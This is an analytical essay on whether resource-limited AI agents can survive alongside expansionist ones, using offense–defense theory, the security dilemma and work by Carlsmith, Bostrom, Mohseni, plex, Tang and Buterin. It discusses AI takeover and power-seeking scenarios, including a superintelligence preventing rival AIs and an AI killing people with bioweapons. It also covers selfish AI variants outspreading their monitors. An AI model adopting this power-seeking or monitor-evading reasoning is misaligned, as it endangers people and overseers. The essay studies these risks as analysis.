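# The offense–defense balance and whether satiable AI agents can stay small

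## Satiable agents, expansionist agents and the cost of defense

The offense–defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, describes how easy attack is relative to defense. If defense is easy, a small country can hold its border against a much larger neighbor that could otherwise take what it wanted with little effort. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Sean Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists the topics scholars have applied the idea to, from the frequency of war in ancient China to the outbreak of the First World War. The theory's most general prediction is that war is more likely when offense has the advantage.

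People who think about the long-term future of artificial intelligence have borrowed the concept of the offense–defense balance. They expect AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and control resources. Some of these agents might want very little, while others might want everything they can get. The question is whether an agent with modest wants could stay small alongside greedy ones, or would have to grow just to keep what it has. Many participants in the debate think the answer depends largely on how many resources defense requires.

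### Two kinds of agent

A satiable agent can fully or almost fully meet its goals with a limited amount of resources. Some writers call such an agent "bounded" instead. An expansionist agent always values more resources or influence, no matter how much it already has.

An AI system might want to run a single research archive forever, keeping the files readable, answering requests and replacing disks when they fail. A few thousand machines and a steady supply of power would be enough, and another million machines would hardly improve the archive. A second system might want as much computing power as possible, so it would still want more after acquiring a million machines.

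People have both satiable and insatiable wants. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives oxygen as an example of a satiable want. A diver whose breathing gear fails will fight to reach the surface, yet almost nobody keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen at home. The page contrasts this with wealth and the admiration of one's peers, which are much harder to get enough of. It also points out that an agent with one satiable want and one insatiable want is insatiable overall. So if the archive system also had an open-ended interest in proving theorems, it would count as expansionist, however modest its needs as an archivist. The page argues that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit. That is a reason to doubt that satiable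 agents will be common, but it doesn't settle what would happen to one that existed, and the archive system here has no goal besides its archive.

In a rich world, such an agent seems easy to satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) observe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that an economy transformed by advanced AI could almost fully satisfy many values with a small fraction of its output, provided those values have diminishing returns in resources. For example, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would pay everyone alive in 2018 a basic income of $40,000 a year. The archive's running costs stay roughly constant as the economy grows, so its share of the economy also shrinks toward zero.

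### Why a limited goal does not limit what the agent needs

That arithmetic covers only the cost of running the archive, and the archive runs on machines that other agents can use.

The expansionist system can want the archive's hardware without being hostile to the archive. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the situation to that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though plenty of people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. People want the land and wood where chimpanzees live, and they can take that territory without giving up any they already hold. Similarly, a system that wants all the computing power it can get has a reason to add the archive's machines to its own if they are worth more to it than the resources it would use to take them.

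The archive system therefore also needs a way to stop others from taking the archive, which could mean hardened software, hidden copies in distant places, guards or weapons. These use energy, materials and computing power beyond what looking after documents requires. Gathering resources only to protect what one already has is defensive accumulation. From the outside it can look just like expansion, because the agent is buying machines in both cases.

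Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check the checks. Each round of tests adds less than the one before, but it still adds something. In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to the archive, a superintelligence cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet, but can still use distant resources to build ever stronger defenses around that region. The book's supplement states the conclusion most strongly, saying that a single thing to defend until the end of time is enough to make an AI prefer that all the universe's resources go into defending it. This argument applies directly to the archive system because it wants to run its archive forever.

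But the argument assumes that the agent gives up little by expanding. Bostrom wrote that the paperclip maker could pursue resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". His case of the guarded home planet likewise assumes a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with self-copying spacecraft that make each new star system very easy to claim. Where other agents already hold the resources, taking them means spending resources on a fight and risking the archive in it. An agent that would accept a one-in-a-billion gain in safety if it required no sacrifice may well turn it down if it required a fight. The definition of a satiable agent includes the words "almost fully" because the archive system might always have some slight use for another machine and still not find it worth a war.

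So the resources an attack requires determine both how much protection the archive system needs and how tempting it is for the system to seize a neighbor's machines to protect itself further.

### The security dilemma

A satiable agent can have reason to accumulate resources for defense even if none of its neighbors is actually expansionist. For example, the archive system's only neighbor could be a second archive system that is just as satiable.

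The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of what can go wrong between two such parties in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one actor takes to be safe make others less safe. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, also by Jervis, traces the dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Even a state that is certain of its neighbor's good intentions today must allow that those intentions may change, and it cannot guarantee its own future conduct to the neighbor.

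The two archives can get into the same trouble. The first doubles its stock of machines and develops tools for finding weaknesses in networks, so that it can repair its own. The second sees a neighbor with twice the computing power and tools that would work equally well against other networks. Someone might retrain that neighbor next year, or steal it and give it other goals, so the second archive arms itself even if it believes the neighbor now cares only about documents. The first notices, and both end up devoting more resources to protection than either wanted.

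An arms race with a truly expansionist agent differs from an ordinary one, even if the two look alike while they are going on. In an ordinary arms race, as Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, all parties would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so some agreement would suit everyone if they can find a way to make it hold. Carlsmith contrasts this with the extreme case of an agent with locust-like values, which prizes growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such an agent gives up nothing it cares about by building weapons, so it has no reason to want the agreement.

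The archive system may be unable to tell which kind of neighbor it has, but in both cases its danger depends partly on how many resources defense takes relative to attack. Carlsmith points out that an agent facing locusts has to build up its arsenal along with them unless it can protect itself with few resources. Between two satiable agents, the security dilemma is much weaker when defense takes few resources, as Jervis argued for states. A neighbor's extra machines are less alarming when it would need an enormous number of them to break through the agent's defenses.

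### The balance as a cost ratio

The relative cost of defense can be expressed as a ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote the standard illustration from a 1995 article by Lynn-Jones. If a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to mount a successful offensive against a defending state that invests $1 million, the offense–defense balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use nearly the same definition, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

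This ratio, *k*, is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of defensive spending. If *k* is 3, the attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defense, and if *k* is 0.5, fifty cents is enough. Conditions are defense-dominant when *k* is well above one and offense-dominant when it is well below one.

The direction of the ratio causes much confusion. Lynn-Jones illustrates it with an imaginary experiment at a US Army training center. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons at market prices. The two commanders repeat the exercise, with more and more money for the attacker, until the attacker wins at some chosen rate, say 90 percent of the time. The ratio measures how much money the attacker needed. A high number means that defense is strong, so Lynn-Jones remarks that the proper name would be the "defense-offense balance". Garfinkel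 and Dafoe instead divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a higher number means easier attack, and Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. From here on, *k* means the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost, so a higher *k* is better for the defender.

The ratio leaves out how rich each side is. If *k* is 3, a defender who spends $1 million still loses to an attacker who has $100 million and is willing to spend $3 million. Lynn-Jones describes the balance as the ease with which power (meaning resources) translates into threat. The danger to the archive depends on both the size of its rivals' holdings and the rate at which they can convert those holdings into a successful attack.

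First-strike advantage, the benefit of moving first, is also separate from the offense–defense balance. Jervis originally treated it as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann argued for keeping the two apart, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. If two agents each keep all their weapons in one building, getting past either agent's prepared defenses might take a very large investment of resources, which makes *k* high, yet each has a strong motive to hit the other's building first. Spending more on the usual defenses would not remove that motive, though dispersing the weapons might.

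There is also no single offense–defense balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The objective matters a great deal for the archive. A rival that wants the machines has to capture them in working order, while a rival that only wants to destroy the archive could set fire to it. The same defensive budget might give a high *k* against the first rival and a low *k* against the second.

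### Chances instead of certainties

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a fixed ratio assumes, among other things, that the balance is the same at every level of spending. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. But doubling the defender's budget can change the ratio. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good. Glaser and Kaufmann's version allows for this because it defines the ratio for what the defender has actually deployed. Both versions still assume that an attack either succeeds or fails and that spending determines which. For some attacks, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, likelihoods and degrees of damage are a more natural measure.

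The more general tool is a contest success function, which economists use to study competition and conflict. The function *F*(*A*, *D*) gives an attack's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Expected success is a probability if the attack can only succeed or fail, such as when the archive either falls or doesn't. If success comes in degrees, it could be the fraction of the archive's machines that the attacker can expect to take.

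To calculate the cost ratio *k* from the function, we choose a level of success for the attacker, find the smallest investment *A* that reaches it against the defender's *D*, and divide *A* by *D*. The ratio depends on the level chosen, which matters for an agent that hopes to last forever. An attacker needs less money for a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the archive than for a one-in-ten chance, so the less risk the archive system will accept, the lower the *k* it faces. For questions about rivals of known size, we can instead fix the ratio of the two budgets and calculate how well the attacker should expect to do.

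Researchers dispute whether anyone can measure these quantities for real conflicts, but the ratio is enough to state the problem exactly: what share of its resources must a satiable agent devote to protection, and does that share stay below one? The archive system uses part of its resources to run the archive, and that part stays about the same size however rich the world becomes. The rest goes to protection. The amount needed for protection depends on *k* and on what rivals can send against the system, which may keep growing for as long as the rivals do. If protection takes everything, the system must expand or lose the archive.

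## The case that small agents must grow or be displaced

Some people expect protection to take everything, which would force a satiable agent to expand or lose what it has. The AI safety researcher known as plex defended a version of this view in a published conversation with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Tang hopes for many AI systems that each look after one community and want nothing beyond it, and calls them "Kamis", or local stewards. The archive system is much like a Kami, except that it looks after documents instead of a community. Plex liked most of Tang's plan but doubted that these stewards would last.

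### Advantages that compound

Plex describes an agent as something that looks ahead at possible futures and steers toward the ones it prefers. A more capable agent sees further and steers better. It can also steer toward futures in which it is even better at steering, for instance by buying computing power that improves its forecasts, so a small lead tends to grow.

Agents that use resources for anything besides competing fall further behind those that don't. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Tang brought up, superintelligent Minds run enormous ships and carry human passengers because they are fond of them. Plex thinks this works only because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If each Mind were out for itself, those that used fewer resources on their passengers would have more for competing and would win after many rounds. A rule requiring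 100,000 conscious humans on every ship wouldn't change much, because each Mind would meet it with as few resources as it could.

The effect is slow at first. Suppose one system reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 percent a round, while another spends a tenth of its gains on passengers and grows by 9 percent. If they start at the same size, the first is about two and a half times as large after 100 rounds and about 96 times as large after 500.

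Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how large a penalty is needed to stop selfish variants of an AI system from spreading. In the model, variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Generous variants leave humans a share *x* of the resources, and selfish variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a selfish variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Selfish variants spread if *σq* is less than *x*. So if generous variants give away 10 percent and monitors catch half of the selfish ones, the penalty has to be at least 20 percent of a selfish variant's resources.

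If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection weakens as selfish variants spread. Mohseni finds that selfish variants take over once their share of the population exceeds 1 − *x*/(*σq*₀), where *x* is the fraction given away, *σ* is the penalty and *q*₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is honest. With 10 percent given away, a penalty of 15 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, that threshold is one sixth.

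These results are about shares, but the archive system needs only a few thousand machines, whatever share that represents. It could keep running them alongside a rival with ten billion. Falling behind hurts it only if the rival's greater size affects the archive, for example through a successful attack or a higher price for electricity.

Plex also worries that a modest agent won't stay modest. Plex expects a reasonably powerful system with some say over its own design to tend toward clearer thinking and greater influence. A community that commissioned a steward might end up with something far more ambitious and not notice in time. This change would come from within the agent, regardless of what its neighbors did or how many resources their attacks took. It is less clear how far the change would go. The archive system would benefit somewhat from understanding its rivals better, but an agent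 content with its archive has no reason to make improvements that take more resources than they are worth to it.

Plex's last argument is that a company earns more the less it restricts its AI systems, and that plenty of owners would happily tell a system to build them a billion-dollar business by itself. Tang had suggested making it widely known that bounded, steerable systems offer better returns, so that building an unbounded one would look as irresponsible as making Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and investors would stay away.

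Tang asked why, in that case, people stopped making Freon. Plex answered that reasonably good replacements existed, switching didn't cost much and there was enough pressure to switch. Nobody, Plex said, has ever held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Tang disputed the history, saying that no perfect replacements were available and that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, set a deadline that pushed companies to develop them. Plex still expected manufacturers to claim to accept limits and then gradually exceed them, because it is easier to hide how unbounded a system is than to detect it.

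If Tang has the history right, a deadline can push people to finish substitutes that aren't yet ready. But a substitute for Freon only had to keep things cold, while a bounded AI system would have to match the profits of an unbounded one. Whether it could is the point in dispute, and neither of them offered figures. Profits mainly affect how many satiable agents people build, so they matter less to the archive system, which already exists.

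### Copying the winner

A modest agent might try to compete with an expansionist by copying its strategies. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage in competition, because they can use the same strategies as their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources and fight in the same way. The two need to differ only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other maximizes well-being.

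If the assumption is true, a majority is fairly safe. Suppose decent agents control 99 percent of resources and a single expansionist controls 1 percent. The decent agents can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the expansionist, and each group can copy the expansionist's strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the expansionist, so together they keep about 99 percent.

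To copy its rival's strategy, though, the archive system would have to grow, acquiring machines as fast as its rival and holding them in reserve. During the contest, nobody could tell from its behavior that it wanted so little. Growing would let a satiable agent keep up if the strategy-stealing assumption is true, but may not be enough otherwise.

Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, several parties might burn vast resources racing to colonize the universe when all of them would rather go slower. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such cases, because everyone involved has a reason to want an agreement and better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

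The strategy-stealing assumption fails when one side's values give it an advantage. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. An agent that must keep humans alive has a weak point that a paperclip maximizer lacks, and one that wants its successors to share its values must spend resources ensuring that they do. The archive system has a similar weakness because it must keep particular files intact, while a rival may care about nothing that an enemy could threaten.

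Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with locust-like values. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would let a fleet travel to the next one 1 percent faster. Locusts would burn it, but a paperclip maximizer wouldn't, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips. A competitor could therefore match the locusts' speed only by destroying the resources it wanted.

Locusts would not agree to stop racing, because they have no other use for the resources that an agreement would save. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a program that defects no matter what the other player does. The remaining option is to prevent such agents from arising or from growing dangerous. That could take strict limits on who may create new agents, settle space or build up military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because such limits could bring totalitarian rule or stagnation, but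 still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control.

The example is deliberately extreme. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the rival from among all possible value systems, and claims no expertise in the physics that determines whether burning a galaxy would add any speed. An audience member pointed out that no full locusts exist today. Carlsmith replied that there is still a gradient toward them, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may outcompete agents that treat it as a means.

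An agent can refuse to disarm without attacking everything in reach. A locust that prizes fast growth grows more slowly when it uses ships to attack a fortress, so a high *k* gives even this agent a reason to go elsewhere. Only an agent that valued the waste itself would attack regardless of how much it lost.

### Agents that want only safety

The political scientist John Mearsheimer reaches a similar conclusion about states without assuming that any of them is greedy. In his theory, offensive realism, fear is enough to make states seek power. He writes in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that states have no higher authority to call for help, so each has to protect itself, and in his view nothing protects a state as well as being far stronger than its rivals. His example is the United States, which no other country in the Western Hemisphere would dare to attack. He concludes that a state's ultimate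 aim is to be the hegemon, the only great power in the system. The essay is the concluding chapter of the updated edition of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*.

*Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002) lists five assumptions behind Mearsheimer's theory: no authority stands above states, great powers have some offensive capability, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states put survival first, and they act rationally. According to Snyder, Kenneth Waltz, whom Mearsheimer treats as the leading defensive realist, would largely accept these assumptions. Yet Waltz held that sensible leaders seek only an appropriate amount of power.

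Snyder traces the disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers place a very high value on security. The states Waltz describes add security until any further gain would mean giving up something worth more. Mearsheimer answers that nobody can calculate the right amount of security or know whether today's amount will be enough tomorrow, so the safest course is to achieve hegemony now. Slenzok makes a similar objection to Snyder's in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, arguing that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal because he neglects economics.

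This assumption also determines whether the archive system ever stops adding defenses. It will never have enough if it ranks the archive's survival above everything else, but if it accepts some risk, it will stop adding them at some point.

Mearsheimer tested the theory on six great powers. Snyder agrees that Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union support it strongly, but suspects selection bias, since it would be hard to find four more aggressive states. The United States and Britain are harder for the theory to explain because neither tried to dominate Europe at the height of its power. Mearsheimer attributes their restraint to the "stopping power of water", the great difficulty armies have in crossing a large body of water to land on a defended shore.

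But this amounts to saying that attack took a lot of resources. Mearsheimer also grants that great powers expand only when the benefits outweigh the likely losses and risks, and otherwise wait for a better moment. So even his theory predicts restraint where *k* is high, though he thinks the states would still be watching for an opportunity. Snyder objects that a theory is very hard to refute if it treats every quiet period as waiting for a chance to expand. Defensive realists expect more than a temporary pause. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, summarizes their view as being that states will stop well short of hegemony if geography, technology or social organization favors the defense.

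A satiable agent may also want a particular kind of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares two offers. If there are ten possible outcomes, for example, the first offer lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25 percent chance. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth takes the first offer, because it can rule out the tenth. An agent that cares about only one outcome takes the second, because a 25 percent chance is better than one in nine.

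The archive system resembles the agent that dreads one outcome. Tarsney argues that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, since it would let them prevent whatever they dread and bring about whatever they want. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are very good without it and agents that would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world of many powers, where nobody can come close to absolute power, the general usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to what an agent will do. If defense took few resources, the archive system would fall under both exceptions, because it would be safe where it is and would have to give up a great deal to conquer others.

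A strong agent might also act against weak ones before they can defend themselves. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a superintelligence might deal with competition. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to build rivals, or it could become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. According to the page, the second option may be unattainable "if some attacks are always costly to defend against". In that case, preventing rivals is safer than trying to outmatch them.

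A small agent that owns nothing worth taking can still be in danger because of what it might become or build. A coalition of superintelligences would have a similar reason to keep out newcomers, since admitting them would mean dividing its resources further. The strong agent need not be expansionist. The If Anyone Builds It page on satiable goals points out that an AI content with a single solar system could still regard humans as a threat, because they might build a competitor.

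The supplement's remark doesn't establish a low *k*, because an attack that takes many resources to defend against may also take many to carry out. The remark still matters for small agents, because if protection against some weapon takes at least a million machines, an archive with a few thousand can't protect itself, even if the attacker would need ten million.

### Displacement without an attack

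An expansionist can also displace a small agent by outbidding it. Suppose the archive system earns $100,000 a year by answering requests and spends $60,000 on electricity, replacement disks and rent. If expansionists seeking the same energy, chips and land for their own growth bid until prices double, the archive's bill rises to $120,000, and it has to shrink or close. Stronger defenses wouldn't help. Rivals may also cut its income by answering the same requests for less.

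Mohseni argues that an AI doesn't have to go to war to leave people worse off, because it can outbid them for land, energy and materials. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, since the total amount of AI is limited. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

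Markets offer small agents little protection from displacement. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that competition could reward goodness, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to demand in proportion to the resources behind it, so they would serve an agent very well if it wanted endless staples and could pay for them.

Mohseni's model shows how long trade can protect a weaker party from a stronger one. The two parties divide one unit of resources, and the stronger one gives up a share only because the weaker one adds to its output. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the stronger party could produce alone. The weaker party's help is then worth 1 − *θ*, and the stronger party will never give up a larger share than that. Suppose new technology makes resources ten times as productive in the weaker party's hands. In the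 form of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, the weaker party then needs only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, so trade can protect it until *θ* reaches 0.9. Once *θ* reaches one, trade can't protect it, however little it needs.

After that, the weaker party's only leverage over an indifferent rival is the damage it can do if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction of what the stronger party could produce with all the resources. That fraction must exceed the share the weaker party needs. If the amount of damage the weaker party can do stays fixed, the fraction shrinks toward zero as the stronger party becomes more capable.

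This is less alarming for an agent with fixed needs if its rival grows only by acquiring more resources. The share of the total held in the archive's few thousand machines then falls as fast as the fraction of damage the archive can do. But if the rival grows by getting more out of each machine, that fraction falls while the archive's share stays the same, and the archive's machines become more tempting to the rival.

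The economist Robin Hanson has argued that what matters most is a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce such a law after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether it cares about the people it protects.

### If nobody could take anything by force

We can test how much of this case depends on attack being easy by supposing that *k* is enormous and everyone knows it, so no agent seizes anything from another.

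Fear would then be a much weaker reason to grow, but it wouldn't disappear. An archive meant to run forever has to allow for weapons nobody has invented yet, so Mearsheimer's point about tomorrow's requirements still applies. An early superintelligence could still stop others from building new agents, since an agent that doesn't exist yet has no defenses.

A small arsenal would be enough to hold off the locusts, so the arms race with them would end. The locusts might still reach every unclaimed galaxy first. That would be a terrible loss for someone who hopes to fill the universe with joy or beauty, and much of Carlsmith's talk is about this kind of loss. The archive system would lose nothing it wants, because it has no use for those galaxies.

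Expansionist agents would keep compounding their gains, and if plex is right about profits, companies would keep building them. Neither trend would destroy a satiable agent that already existed and kept its goals. Tang thinks defense dominance would make the problem of rogue actors almost trivial.

But plex describes another way to lose that involves no attack. People hand one decision after another to AI systems because it is convenient and helps them win, until they no longer control anything important. Plex thinks this could take as little as a few years. The archive system could make the same mistake by letting a cheaper outside system manage its disks, then its budget and finally its security. Its defenses would not prevent this, because it would be granting the access itself.

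Crowding out would continue too, but only against agents that have to buy what they need. If the archive system owned its land and solar panels outright, rising prices would increase their value, and with such strong defenses it could keep both. But its disks would still wear out, and to stop buying replacements it would need a factory with its own materials, tools and power. Owning more of its supplies would make the archive system less vulnerable to its rivals' bidding, but would also make it larger.

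## The case that cheap defense lets small agents stay small

A reader of *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang's plan for local stewards, objected that AI systems with limited concerns don't obviously form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The reader argued that some group of AIs would drop its limits, either on purpose or because its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended, and gain a huge advantage. Tang agreed about offense-dominant environments but claimed that bounded and cooperative strategies become evolutionarily stable where defense dominates, so people should work to make defense dominant.

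### What evolutionary stability requires

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has adopted it, a small group of newcomers with a different strategy can't spread. Let *E*(*S*, *T*) be the payoff from following strategy *S* in an encounter with an agent that follows *T*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *T*, one of two conditions holds. The first is that *E*(*S*, *S*) is greater than *E*(*T*, *S*), so newcomers do worse against the established agents than those agents do against one another. The second is that these payoffs are equal and *E*(*S*, *T*) is greater than *E*(*T*, *T*), so newcomers fall behind as they begin to meet each other. Biologists measure payoffs in offspring. For AI agents the closest equivalent is growth in resources, because an agent with more resources can run more copies of itself.

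Suppose 100 archive systems each hold ten units of resources and devote one to defense. If *k* is 3, a raider uses three units to seize an archive's other nine. It gains six, so raiding will spread even though *k* is well above one. If *k* is 12, the raider uses 12 units to seize nine. It might still ruin an archive or two, but it loses three units each time, so raiders can't spread.

Suppose an expansionist never attacks anyone and instead builds solar farms on unclaimed land, using five units to gain ten. It grows every year while the archives stay the same size, so its strategy spreads however high *k* is. Taken literally, Tang's claim fails as long as there is unclaimed land worth having. It might hold if the stewards banded together against any neighbor that outgrew them, and Tang does describe the strategies as cooperative. But the stewards would then be using force against an agent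 that had attacked nobody, which requires more than cheap defense.

The archive system doesn't need evolutionary stability, because a shrinking share of the world's resources doesn't hurt it by itself. It does need attacks to stay unprofitable after some of its rivals have become enormous. The definition of evolutionary stability doesn't cover that case, because it concerns newcomers that are still rare.

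### Buterin's program for favoring defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a program for making defense dominant. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (*d/acc*, 2025). The name is a play on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin argues that people should speed up technologies that help protection more than attack, and among those prefer the ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

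Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. Mountains helped Switzerland and the highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, stay independent, while the open Eurasian steppe favored conquerors. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Someone might also set themselves up as everyone's protector and never step down.

He matches defenses to the ways an AI might take over. Better computer security guards against hacking, disease protection guards against an engineered plague, and tools that help people spot manipulation guard against persuasion. He also wants physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break.

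Buterin's most detailed example concerns disease. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI named Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives one AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant tests that lead infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, and Buterin grants that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot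 to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

The argument holds only if the attacker does not control the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. All three conditions are harder to meet if one AI is far ahead of the rest. Buterin accepts this, writing that defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where nobody keeps up with the leader. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

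The archive system is far from second-strongest, so it needs defenses that don't require it to be large. Some of the technologies Buterin favors would suit it well. Once somebody has published secure software, a small agent can run the same program as a large one, and the extra copy takes almost no resources to make, whereas each additional guard or interceptor takes materials and energy. Buterin also proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and does catastrophic harm. That would push companies with large budgets to secure the power stations and networks that the archive system depends on but can't protect on its own.

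Buterin describes this approach as "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. But the same defenses can also help an expansionist agent, which risks less by attacking someone else's computers once its own are secure.

Buterin himself has doubts about whether a balance among many AIs would last. Ethereum's community had to make a deliberate, coordinated effort to keep any single version of the software from running most of the network, and it cut the leading version's share from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. But he worries that among superintelligent AIs, the strongest might improve itself so quickly that nothing could restore the balance.

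### States that are content with what they have

International relations scholars worked out much of this reasoning decades earlier. Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, which defensive realists draw on, explains how cheap defense can keep an arms race from escalating indefinitely.

Suppose two archive systems own machines that are equally useful for protection and attack, and *k* is 2. If the first system adds 100 machines, the second can restore its former safety by adding 50. The first then responds with 25, and the additions keep shrinking until the first has added about 133 machines in total and the second about 67. If *k* is 0.5, the second system has to respond to the first 100 machines with 200, the first responds with 400, and the additions keep doubling with no natural end.

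Jervis also argued that when defense is much stronger than offense, either side can accept having far smaller forces than the other. Small, weak states can then hold off large ones or deter them by threatening unacceptable losses. When offense is stronger, even a contented state may have to behave like an aggressor. In 1799 the French government wanted only to protect the Republic and keep what it had won, but it went to war because it believed quick victories were the only way to break up the coalition against it.

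A second variable in Jervis's account is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Hidden backup copies, for example, protect the archive without threatening anyone, so they give its neighbors less reason to arm than tools that could also break into networks would.

Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, treats the security dilemma as central to the theory. Without it, rational states that wanted only security would never have arms races or wars with one another. States should therefore consider restraint, as well as building weapons, as a way to become safer. Offensive realists advised the United States to slow China's economic growth, while defensive realists recommended more cooperative policies toward China, such as limits on missile defense.

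Mearsheimer objected in the journal *Security Studies* that Glaser's theory is normative and doesn't explain what states do. States have often started wars that a cautious security-seeker would have avoided. Defensive realists blame such wars on ideology or domestic politics, including the militarism and extreme nationalism of early 20th-century Europe (Rendall 2022). Critics consider these explanations ad hoc. Offensive realists offer the simpler explanation that expansion often does make a state safer. Mearsheimer applies it even to the attempted conquests by Hitler and Japan.

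The archive system has to survive the neighbors it has, whichever explanation is right. A high *k* helps even against a neighbor that miscalculates, because a foolish attack is more likely to fail. But it won't necessarily prevent the attack, and an archive with a few thousand machines may not survive many such attacks.

Jervis also imagined a world in which every state was a self-sufficient island that needed only a small army and modest shore defenses. Most states would be safe there, but very weak ones would still be vulnerable and very large ones could threaten others. The archive system might be very weak compared with an expansionist that has been growing for centuries.

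Defense also may not stay dominant. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defense to keep its advantage, so they felt safe with a relaxed military posture. Germany was dissatisfied with its position and put money and attention into breaking the stalemate, which led to blitzkrieg. Similarly, an expansionist agent that can't gain from today's weapons has a strong reason to invent new ones, while a satiable agent may see little need to prepare for them.

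### When conquest stopped paying

The political scientist Shiping Tang thinks that offensive and defensive realists are each right about a different period. In his 2010 article *Social evolution of international politics*, he argues that the international system evolved from a world that fits offensive realism into one that fits defensive realism. In *The Social Evolution of International Politics* (2013), he dates this change to between 1648 and 1945.

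On this account, the change came from within the system. Conquest at first benefited aggressive states, which absorbed neighbors that couldn't resist them. This left fewer, larger states, which were harder to conquer. Later attempts more often ended in disaster for the attacker, so selection began to work against conquerors, and the surviving states learned from the failures.

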